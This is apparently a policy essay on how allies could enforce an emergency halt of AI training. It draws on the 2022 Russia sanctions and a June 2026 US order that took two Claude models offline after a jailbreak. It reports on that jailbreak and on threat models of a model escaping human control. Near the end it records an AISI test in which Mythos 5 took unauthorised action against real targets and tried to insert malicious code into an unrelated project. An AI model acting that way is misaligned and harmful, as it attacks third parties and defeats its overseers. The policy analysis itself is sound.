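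### Four months of preparation

Mattingly's CNN report *Inside the months of work that allowed the US and its allies* dates the first American work on the sanctions to October 2021. By mid-November the Treasury, State and Commerce Departments were seeking allies' support. Senior American officials then spent 10 to 15 hours a week on secure calls with the EU and its members, according to the Financial Times' *The New Era of Financial Warfare* (2022). European officials at first doubted the American warnings, but in early February a small American team visited Britain, France, Belgium and Germany to settle the last details.

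The EU ran its part of the sanctions effort from the office of the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Member states had weakened the EU's earlier sanctions on Belarus by winning exceptions for their own industries, and EU officials wanted to avoid a repeat.

| Date (2022) | Measure | Prepared before the crisis? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February | First American and British sanctions on Russian banks | Yes |
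| 23 February | First EU package | Yes |
| 24 February | American export controls and wider bank sanctions | Yes |
| 25 February | Second EU package, with export controls | Yes |
| 26 February | Joint promise to cut some banks off from SWIFT and freeze central-bank reserves | SWIFT yes, reserves hardly |
| 28 February | American and EU bans on dealings with the central bank; Switzerland joins | Hardly |
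| 12 March | Seven Russian banks lose access to SWIFT | Yes |

SWIFT is the messaging network that banks use to arrange international payments. Officials had discussed cutting Russia off from it for months, and only European reluctance kept that step out of the first sanctions.

The freeze on the Russian central bank's reserves was the main improvised measure. A few hours after the invasion began, Canada's finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, sent Washington a written plan for it. Italy's prime minister, Mario Draghi, argued for the freeze at an EU summit that night. On Saturday he settled the details with the US Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen. The same day, the leaders of six countries and the European Commission announced the plan in the Commission's *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures* (2022). Japan joined on Sunday, according to US Trade Monitor's *Western countries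 pledge sanctions related to SWIFT & Russia's Central Bank* (2022).

The announcement was only a promise, which officials had the rest of the weekend to turn into law. British Treasury staff rushed to finish before the London markets opened at 7:00 on Monday. The governments eventually froze roughly $300 billion, nearly half of Russia's reserves. They took four days to get from a proposal to binding measures, about as long as the joint interest-rate cut of 2008 took. But the people involved had already worked together for months on closely related sanctions, so four days is a poor estimate of how long governments would need without that preparation.

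The governments hurried because Russia could have moved its money, and an EU official told the Financial Times that Moscow had reportedly begun placing orders to do so. Copies of an AI model could also be moved before a halt order takes effect. To guard against this, American officials could show allies a draft of the order and serve it only when the allies' matching orders were ready, much as the governments in 2022 agreed on the freeze before they announced it. The model would continue training in the meantime, so this would be a poor choice if it could cause harm within hours.

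### Many orders with similar contents

The American export controls gave other governments a reason to write their own. The controls restricted American technology going to Russia and many goods that foreign factories made with that technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) exempted countries that committed to "substantially similar" controls from the rules on foreign-made goods. The Dutch and Japanese exemptions for chip equipment in 2024 followed the same principle.

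Washington exempted 32 countries at once: the 27 EU members, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand. Some had promised controls but not yet introduced any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 746* (2024) lists 38 economies. South Korea joined in March 2022, four European countries outside the EU in April, and Taiwan in February 2023. A halt law should not exempt a country on a promise alone. If American penalties lapsed as soon as Britain promised a matching order, the London staff could train the model without penalty until Britain issued that order.

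British ministers could act over a weekend because a 2018 sanctions law lets them make regulations that take effect before Parliament votes. They have no comparable power designed for AI models. The EU needed the agreement of all its members, but it could amend an existing 2014 regulation on Russia.

Switzerland also had a 2014 ordinance to build on. 24 News HD's *Switzerland adopts same sanctions as EU against Russia* (2022) reports that the country hesitated for days and at first promised only that nobody would use it to get around EU sanctions. On 28 February it adopted the EU packages of 23 and 25 February and froze the listed assets immediately, according to SECO's *Switzerland adopts EU sanctions against Russia* (2022). Lenz & Staehelin's *Switzerland adopts EU sanctions against Russia* (2022), a law firm note, describes how the government did this by quickly revising the old ordinance.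 The government reserved the right to judge each later EU package separately. A halt law could likewise give ministers a standing order to which they need only add a model's name.

Despite the coordination, the national lists differed substantially. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, compiled the bans of 35 countries, which together covered 36 percent of the value of Russia's pre-war imports.

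The allies also stayed united by leaving out the sanctions that would have hurt them most. Europe bought nearly half its natural gas from Russia, so the first sanctions spared most Russian energy exports. Governments have less room for such compromises in a halt, because an exception for one ally's most valuable data centre could let the training run finish there.

### How much trade leaked

EU and British sales to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply after the sanctions began. All three belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with few checks. In *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) used monthly trade records from 2017 to 2023 to estimate how much of the increase was evasion. They compared sanctioned goods with other goods, the three countries with the rest of the world, and the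 months before the sanctions with the months after. An economic boom in Kazakhstan would probably raise sales of both kinds of goods, so a larger rise in sales of sanctioned goods suggests that someone was sending them on to Russia.

Sales of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by about 25 to 45 percent more than sales of other goods. Traders set up the new routes within two to four months. About half of the abnormal exports never appeared in the import records of the country named on the paperwork, probably because goods that were supposed to pass through Russia stayed there. This missing trade was worth more than $2 billion in each of 2022 and 2023.

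Even so, this rerouting replaced only about a tenth of the sanctioned goods that the EU and Britain had stopped selling directly to Russia. China and Turkey replaced far more. *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) found a similar pattern in data up to 2024, with larger sales from India as well.

Russian customs records allow a broader estimate because they include all suppliers. Egorov and colleagues compared sanctioned and unsanctioned imports before and after the invasion. Imports of products from countries that had banned them fell by 62 percent relative to other imports, but imports of the same products from friendlier countries rose by almost 150 percent. Total imports of sanctioned products fell by only 27 percent, so the other routes made up for about half of the loss. Most of the extra goods from friendlier countries had been made elsewhere, particularly in the countries that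 had imposed the sanctions.

Researchers disagree more about the goods that matter most to the war. The KSE Institute in Kyiv tracks 50 types of product, such as chips and machine tools, that Western governments consider critical to Russian weapons. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) report in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that the value of Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half for long periods, and that about 75 percent now come from China. But the FREE Network, a group of economic research institutes, puts such imports in 2023 at $12.5 billion, 2 percent below the pre-war level. It attributes 5.7 percent of them to Turkey and 4.2 percent to the United Arab Emirates. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found in *Working Around Sanctions* that countries that had not sanctioned Russia had fully replaced the lost supply for 73 percent of strategic product types.

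The KSE Institute's figure probably makes the sanctions look too effective. Russia no longer publishes detailed trade statistics, so the institute relies on what other countries report, and it acknowledges that this undercounts evasion. The United Arab Emirates reports no usable figures. The FREE Network's figure understates the sanctions' effect, because it measures spending and Russia was paying higher prices. If prices had risen by 40 percent, for example, $12.5 billion would have bought about 30 percent fewer goods than before the war. Egorov and colleagues nevertheless found no fall in imports of the critical components used directly in weapons, which is the most worrying result for enforcing an AI halt this way.

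### What evasion cost Russia

*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) examines the prices Russia paid. Chinese exporters raised their prices to Russia for export-controlled goods by an average of 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, while prices for similar goods sold elsewhere rose by 9 percent, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). Russia spent 76 percent more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but bought 13 percent fewer (Fortune, 2025). Turkish exporters charged Russia 25 to 55 percent more for sanctioned goods than they charged other customers.

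Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, estimate that by 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid for the most critical goods, a premium of about 300 percent. But Russia's average premium over the world price, across all its suppliers, was below 50 percent for most of the war. The estimates vary with how researchers treat unusual prices and combine products, but most show that Russia paid extra.

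Russian companies could not fully absorb these costs. Those that had relied on imports later banned lost 14 percent of their revenue compared with similar companies, and those in science and technology lost about 20 percent. Egorov and colleagues found no recovery in 2023. Emlinger and Lefebvre add that Russia's new suppliers had generally charged less than its old ones before the war, which suggests that their goods were of lower quality.

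### Enforcement up to 2026

The coalition gradually closed some of the gaps. In February 2023 the EU restricted the transit through Russia of goods with both civilian and military uses. Suspicious exports to Russia's neighbours then began to fall, but traders had already used the route for most of a year.

The United States also threatened secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned country. A presidential order of December 2023 allowed penalties against foreign banks that helped Russia's arms industry. The effect was clearest in India, whose monthly exports to Russia of one group of critical electronics rose from at most about $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. They fell to $7 million in September, after a senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks about such business in July. EconPol's *Russia Monitor* (2024) found that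 payment difficulties were reducing Russian imports more generally.

Banks were useful to the coalition because even a company with no American business usually needs a bank that does business in America. Chupilkin and colleagues found less rerouting of goods that depend heavily on trade finance. If a foreign data centre took over a halted training run, governments could put similar pressure on it through its bank or chip supplier. But in the Indian case, exports kept rising for a month after the warning.

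The allies cooperated less closely after the US administration changed in January 2025. That March, European officials complained that the United States had scaled back joint work against evasion, according to The Moscow Times' *Europe Says U.S. Scaled Back Russian Sanctions Evasion Enforcement* (2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Failure to Effectively Use U.S. Sanctions and Export Controls Against Russia* (2025) summarises a report alleging that the new administration immediately stopped the routine updates that had kept up the pressure. Existing American export controls were still in force in December, as Mondaq's *Current State of U.S. Export Controls* (2025) shows. But Russian buyers keep finding new intermediaries, so a list becomes less effective if it isn't updated.

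The United States was still willing to pressure Russia's customers. It imposed an extra 25 percent duty on Indian goods in August 2025 and removed the duty in early 2026 after India promised to stop importing Russian oil, according to Global Trade Alert.

The EU kept adding sanctions but had to bargain over them. Its April 2026 package prepared a ban on maritime services for Russian oil, though the ban depends on agreement among the G7 countries, as Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) explains. At the request of Greece, which has one of the world's largest fleets of gas tankers, the EU's 21st package, agreed in July, let EU companies continue to transfer Russian liquefied gas bound for other countries, according to the Ukrainian government's *Sanctions Monitoring Report July 2026* (2026). A long AI halt would give allies similar chances to ask for exceptions, since the American order needs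 renewal every 90 days and each matching order might too.

### Attrition and a complete stop

The sanctions were worth imposing even though they leaked, because they are part of a campaign of attrition. Each weapon Russia cannot build helps Ukraine, and each extra dollar it spends on ball bearings is unavailable for something else. A halt order, by contrast, is often meant to prevent one project from finishing. If the staff can finish it in even one place, the order only delays it, and the amount of leakage determines the length of the delay.

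Suppose that 60 days of training remain in the Friday example, and that the American and British sites stop but the Dutch site does not. The Dutch machines provide a quarter of the original computing power, so they would need about 240 days to finish. The halt would delay the model by 180 days, which is long enough for the Dutch parliament to pass an emergency law, but the model would still be completed if parliament did nothing. Higher prices might not prevent this either. Russia has to pay them for as long as the war lasts, whereas a developer pays for a training run once and may expect to earn billions from the model.

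Some halts could be useful even with leakage. If the danger is that thousands of people might misuse a publicly sold model, cutting off most of them would reduce the harm. But a single running copy could be enough to cause disaster if the model itself might escape human control. Officials would therefore need to specify the danger before deciding how many allies they need.

A copied model can also leave the country much faster than physical goods, although the staff would still need machines to run it on.

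### Whether anyone could hide a training run

This need for machines is the best reason to think an AI halt could leak less than the sanctions did. Chips are easy to hide in transit, and Risinger and colleagues mention smugglers who used dummy servers to disguise American chips bound for China. But training a large model requires connecting thousands of chips to each other and to a power supply. The largest sites need their own substations or power plants, and satellites can photograph their cooling equipment.

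An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training if it runs at 40 percent of its peak speed. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, would take roughly 2.9 million chip-days. The table assumes that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

| Work remaining | Time allowed | H100 chips needed | Power |
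|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 90 days | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| Whole run | One year | 8,000 | 11 megawatts |
| Last tenth | 90 days | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| Last tenth | One year | 800 | 1.1 megawatts |

A developer who wanted to train a new model of this size quickly would need a site that is hard to hide, and a larger run would need a proportionally larger site. A team that had a copy of a nearly finished model and could train it slowly could use part of an ordinary commercial data centre, and would need even less space with newer chips. Governments would therefore have a better chance of stopping a training run completely if they ordered the halt early.

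It is not yet clear whether an AI halt would leak as badly as the sanctions did. A census of data centres outside the likely coalition would help answer this. If only a few dozen could finish a large training run within a year, diplomats could approach each host government. If thousands could, the halt would probably leak much as the sanctions did.

Allies could also use a harmless model to test whether staff could resume training abroad before being found. A developer would give a saved copy to a small team, which would try to resume training on rented machines in another country without help from head office. Investigators would try to find the team using electricity data, satellite images and cloud companies' records. If the team needed two to four months, as the traders did in 2022, and investigators found it within a week, allies would have time to intervene before training resumed.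 If the team resumed training over a weekend and nobody noticed, a halt that covered only the United States and its allies would probably fail against staff determined to continue.

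## The US order against two Claude models in June 2026

Allied help matters most when a developer or its staff refuse to stop. In June 2026 the United States took a frontier model offline worldwide for the first time and needed no help from allies, because the developer obeyed. The Commerce Department sent the order to Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, and Anthropic switched off two of them for every customer in less than five hours.

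### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards and offered it to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic limited it to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations work to find and fix flaws before attackers can use them. The government knew Fable's release was planned and did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

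Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe how the order came about. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and then told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, followed at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

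The timing was almost the same as in the Friday example. The letter arrived at 22:21 London time, and by 3:00 on Saturday British officials would have had nothing left to switch off.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted by News Times (2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not an American citizen or lawful resident, so the rule also covered many of Anthropic's own employees. Americans could legally have continued to use both models, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials may have wanted this outcome, since City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* mentions reports that they had originally meant to force a complete withdrawal.

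### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department had regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy Departments, according to S&P Global (2026). The department can therefore act quickly, but the officials responsible for relations with allies may have no say.

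Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers the letter cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when an export might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used these powers to restrict users in Britain and Canada too, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

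Anthropic was also probably not exporting anything. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights, the numbers set during training, would probably qualify. But someone who sends Fable a prompt receives only an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

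The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory might copy much of Fable's ability without seeing its weights, by training its own model on enough of Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes recover a finished program's source code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code, not the program.

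No court settled the question while the models were offline. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's customers, an American legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later.

The June letter would have been a poor candidate for recognition abroad. The British recognition statute sketched earlier would require a foreign order to state the danger and rest on a power comparable to a British one. Lutnick's letter was secret until journalists obtained it the following week, and it applied "until further notice", unlike the short provisional orders in the FRONTIER Act. A British minister asked to match it on the Saturday would have had to defend a measure whose legal basis was in doubt even in Washington.

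### What the government feared

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It understood the problem to be the jailbreak, which essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws.

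Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment of the risks.

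Officials may also have worried about who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Some news reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. An export control makes more sense as a response to this worry than to a faulty safeguard, which Americans could exploit as easily as foreigners.

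The amount of leakage depends on which danger the order was meant to prevent. If that danger was the behaviour in Amazon's report, leakage was close to total, because people could get the same results from models that remained available. If it was the full hacking ability of Mythos, which Anthropic says no other model matched, there was probably very little leakage.

Anthropic complied but objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would block nearly all new frontier models. It did support a government power to stop unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process. On 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick for his evidence and his criteria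 for ending the order. Two of them, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. All the approved organisations were American. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. The table shows which customers could use each model.

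| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | The public worldwide | Approved American organisations, with talks on adding others, including foreign partners |

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls completely on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, although it also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. The department gave up none of its claimed authority, and the law firm Spencer Fane titled its note on the outcome *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our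 disposal" if they did not cooperate before a release.

### How allied governments responded

There is no public sign that the US government consulted any ally before sending the letter or asked one to act afterwards. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes the suspension as unilateral and "without prior notice". No ally is known to have restricted the models itself. Allies had little reason to, since Anthropic had already switched the models off. The European Commission also could not enforce the AI Act's rules on such models until August.

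On Sunday 14 June the European Commission said it was assessing the order's practical effects, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026). Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The Commission acknowledged that the models raised "serious cyber security concerns", according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), but called this a shared challenge. The EU's cybersecurity agency had received access to Mythos only at the start of June. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later raised the ban with the Trump administration, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met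 on Anthropic Access Following Ban*.

Britain asked for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* repeats a Telegraph report in which a source close to President Trump gave the request "zero chance". A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that Britain was "in touch with the US Government" but declined to comment on American export decisions (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release, so the government had more evidence of its own about them than most allies did. When a peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent dangerous launches, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to handle the risks.

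French ministers responded by promising to build French AI. Roland Lescure, the economy minister, told the National Assembly that Fable was both potentially very useful and extremely dangerous, according to the official record of *Accès à Fable 5*. He said the danger was that someone might use it against France or that France might lose access. He pointed to €650 million of extra investment announced that morning. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said France could not rely solely on the goodwill of certain partners. At the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, President Emmanuel Macron led talks on sharing advanced models with "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

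The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, was less critical. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said on 14 June (Newsday, 2026). He thought it would be a mistake to keep depending on a few American suppliers.

These governments were mostly complaining about losing a product they wanted to use. Nobody had asked them to help the United States stop dangerous work, so none of their statements was a decision about whether to help.

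### A test of compliance

The June order took effect worldwide because Anthropic controlled the models and obeyed the American government. A user in Paris connected to Fable without having a copy of it, so Anthropic, in California, could end that user's access. It also removed the models from the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are American companies. The French council warned that hosting the machines in France would not have prevented the cutoff.

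The events of June don't show what would happen in the Friday example, where the London staff have their own copy and head office will not help. No foreign court considered the letter, and no foreign police force tried to enforce it. Anthropic also had strong reasons to comply. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and the company, which investors valued at $965 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public.

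The order also did not clearly restrict training. It covered exports and transfers, including access by foreign nationals, so American employees in California could apparently have continued to train and use the models. Engineers in London who already had a copy might argue that they were not transferring it to anyone. The FRONTIER Act would close this gap by covering development and internal use directly.

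A second such letter might not take a model offline everywhere. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect information about users' citizenship, according to HSF Kramer (2026). A developer that could check nationality could cut off foreigners and continue to serve Americans. This would satisfy an export control but would not contain a model that was dangerous no matter who used it.

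### Speed and trust

The June order is encouraging for anyone who mainly cares about speed. With one letter, an official stopped public use of a frontier model in every country on a Friday night, whereas the allied governments that froze Russia's reserves in 2022 needed four days. If most future emergencies involve a large American company running its model on machines it controls, the US government may seldom need allies in the first few hours. Informal requests can also work. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that weeks earlier the company had quickly cut off a foreign telecoms company's access to Mythos when the government asked.

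Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) emphasises the damage to cooperation. The EU had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days. The think tank argues that restrictions on foreign safety institutes weaken the shared evidence and trust that governments would need in a crisis. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told The Irish Times that the order blocked allies just when they were supposed to be using the model to defend their own computers.

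Both readings are plausible because they concern different kinds of emergency. The United States could act quickly without allies when the company obeyed, but it would need their trust if a company or its staff did not. The damage also seems limited so far. In late June, while the restrictions were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. It also quotes Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, who wanted partners to help design such controls and apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

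The choice of export law probably caused much of the resentment. It turned a safety concern into a rule against foreigners, and the exceptions of 26 June, all for American organisations, strengthened the impression that foreigners were being singled out. A halt that applied equally to Americans would avoid the charge of discrimination, though allies might still object to the secrecy.

In the longer term, the order could lead to a loss of American control over the models. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab warned in Nolan (2026), *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, that unilateral control might encourage allies to depend less on American AI. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can build competing models and wants it to secure access through contracts, backed by the threat of trade measures. Such contracts could make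 a later halt more expensive to obey unless they contained an exception for emergencies. If a European company did train a model as capable as Mythos on its own machines, the Commerce Department could not shut it down by sending an order to an American company.

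## Convincing allies that an AI emergency is real

To get matching orders in the Friday example, Washington would have to persuade British and Dutch ministers to close data centres over a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. Governments have tried to convince allies of hidden threats before, with widely varying results.

### Iraq, Salisbury and Ukraine

| | Iraqi weapons, 2003 | Salisbury poisoning, 2018 | Ukraine, 2021–22 |
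|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Intercepted calls, satellite photographs, defectors' accounts | Laboratory analysis of the poison, intelligence on Russia's weapons programme | Satellite photographs of troops, intelligence on Russian plans |
| Audience | UN Security Council, in public | EU and NATO members, mostly in private | NATO members in private, then the press |
| Doubters | France, Germany, Russia | France for about a day; Austria, Greece and others declined to expel anyone | France, Germany and, in public, Ukraine itself |
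| Result | Three allies sent combat troops 43 days later | 28 other countries and NATO expelled Russian officials, most of them 22 days after the attack | More than 30 countries joined sanctions, but only once the invasion had begun |

On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. Other governments could study his photographs but not question his sources. One of the most important was an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. German intelligence had warned the Americans that it could not confirm his story. Three days after Powell's speech, the German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, said publicly that he was "not convinced". Ten central and eastern European governments called the evidence compelling, in a statement drafted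 before Powell spoke.

Outside experts settled whether documents about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were authentic. Washington gave the documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency in early February, and about a month later the agency's head told the Security Council that they were not. The invasion went ahead anyway, and American inspectors later found no stockpiles of the weapons.

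Britain had a stronger case in 2018. On 4 March someone used a nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Eight days later Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible. A government laboratory had identified the poison as a Novichok, a type that the Soviet Union developed, and British officials had intelligence that Russia had made small amounts of it in the previous decade. A French government spokesman wanted firmer proof, but the next day President Macron joined the British, German and American leaders in blaming Russia.

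Britain also invited international chemical weapons inspectors to take their own samples. They confirmed the poison's identity on 12 April, 17 days after most of the expulsions. Britain's allies had therefore acted mainly on its word, but they knew the inspectors would soon expose a false claim about the poison. Expelling a few diplomats was also a smaller sacrifice than closing a data centre.

When American officials warned that Russia would invade Ukraine, French and German officials could see the Russian troops in photographs, but many doubted that President Putin would order them to attack. General Thierry Burkhard, who led the French armed forces, later said French analysts had expected an invasion to cost Russia too much. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road. The mistakes over Iraq had made some Europeans slower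 to believe American warnings.

The governments that doubted the warnings were never fully persuaded, but they had still helped prepare sanctions for an attack they did not expect. Allies could likewise draft matching halt orders and decide what evidence they would need, without first agreeing that the danger was likely.

How easily American officials could convince allies would depend on the danger. If they said that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, an ally could test the model, much as international inspectors tested samples from the Salisbury poisoning. If they said that the model would escape human control after another month of training, allies would have to trust a forecast, as with the American warning that Russia would invade Ukraine. But ministers could not wait to see whether the forecast was right, because a halt order would be useful only before the model escaped.

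### The network of AI institutes

Several allies already have government institutes that test AI models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, a 2026 post by Britain's AI Security Institute). The Netherlands takes part only through the EU.

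Governments founded the network in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that they renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and made Britain its coordinator. The new name reflects a narrower focus on the science of testing. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance, which explains how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. The guidance is for routine evaluations by independent testers, so an ally could not use it as an emergency procedure. The American institute, CAISI, also has national priorities. NIST (2026), its parent agency, promised that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

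Some of the institutes have practised working together. UK AISI lists an international exercise from July 2025 that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The British and American institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before their release in late 2024, and in 2026 they assessed the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. In 2026 Britain also agreed to work more closely with Australia's institute and with Germany, which is not a separate member of the network. These contacts are AI's closest equivalent to the way central bankers regularly compared views before 2008, but they are mostly between technical staff, who cannot order a halt.

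Companies have to report some incidents to their own regulators. Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models should report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A California law in force since January 2026 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither sets up a channel for alerting other allied governments, so California could receive a report without the British government hearing about it.

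*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), examines emergencies in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. It finds no common framework for analysing these incidents, no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. Without such thresholds, governments would also struggle to declare an emergency jointly. The report recommends a shared definition, mandatory incident reports, regular exercises and closer coordination between institutes and government departments. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) found that researchers still wrote almost exclusively about preventing a loss of control rather than responding to one.

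Governments may not build such a system until something goes wrong. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. By then it would be too late for the exercises RAND recommends.

### What experts could establish, and when

In July 2026, AI models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project unrelated to the test. The attempt failed, and the institute knew of no real harm. It published its findings on 4 August. In a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, the institute said it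 was uncertain how far the model had recognised that its targets were real people.

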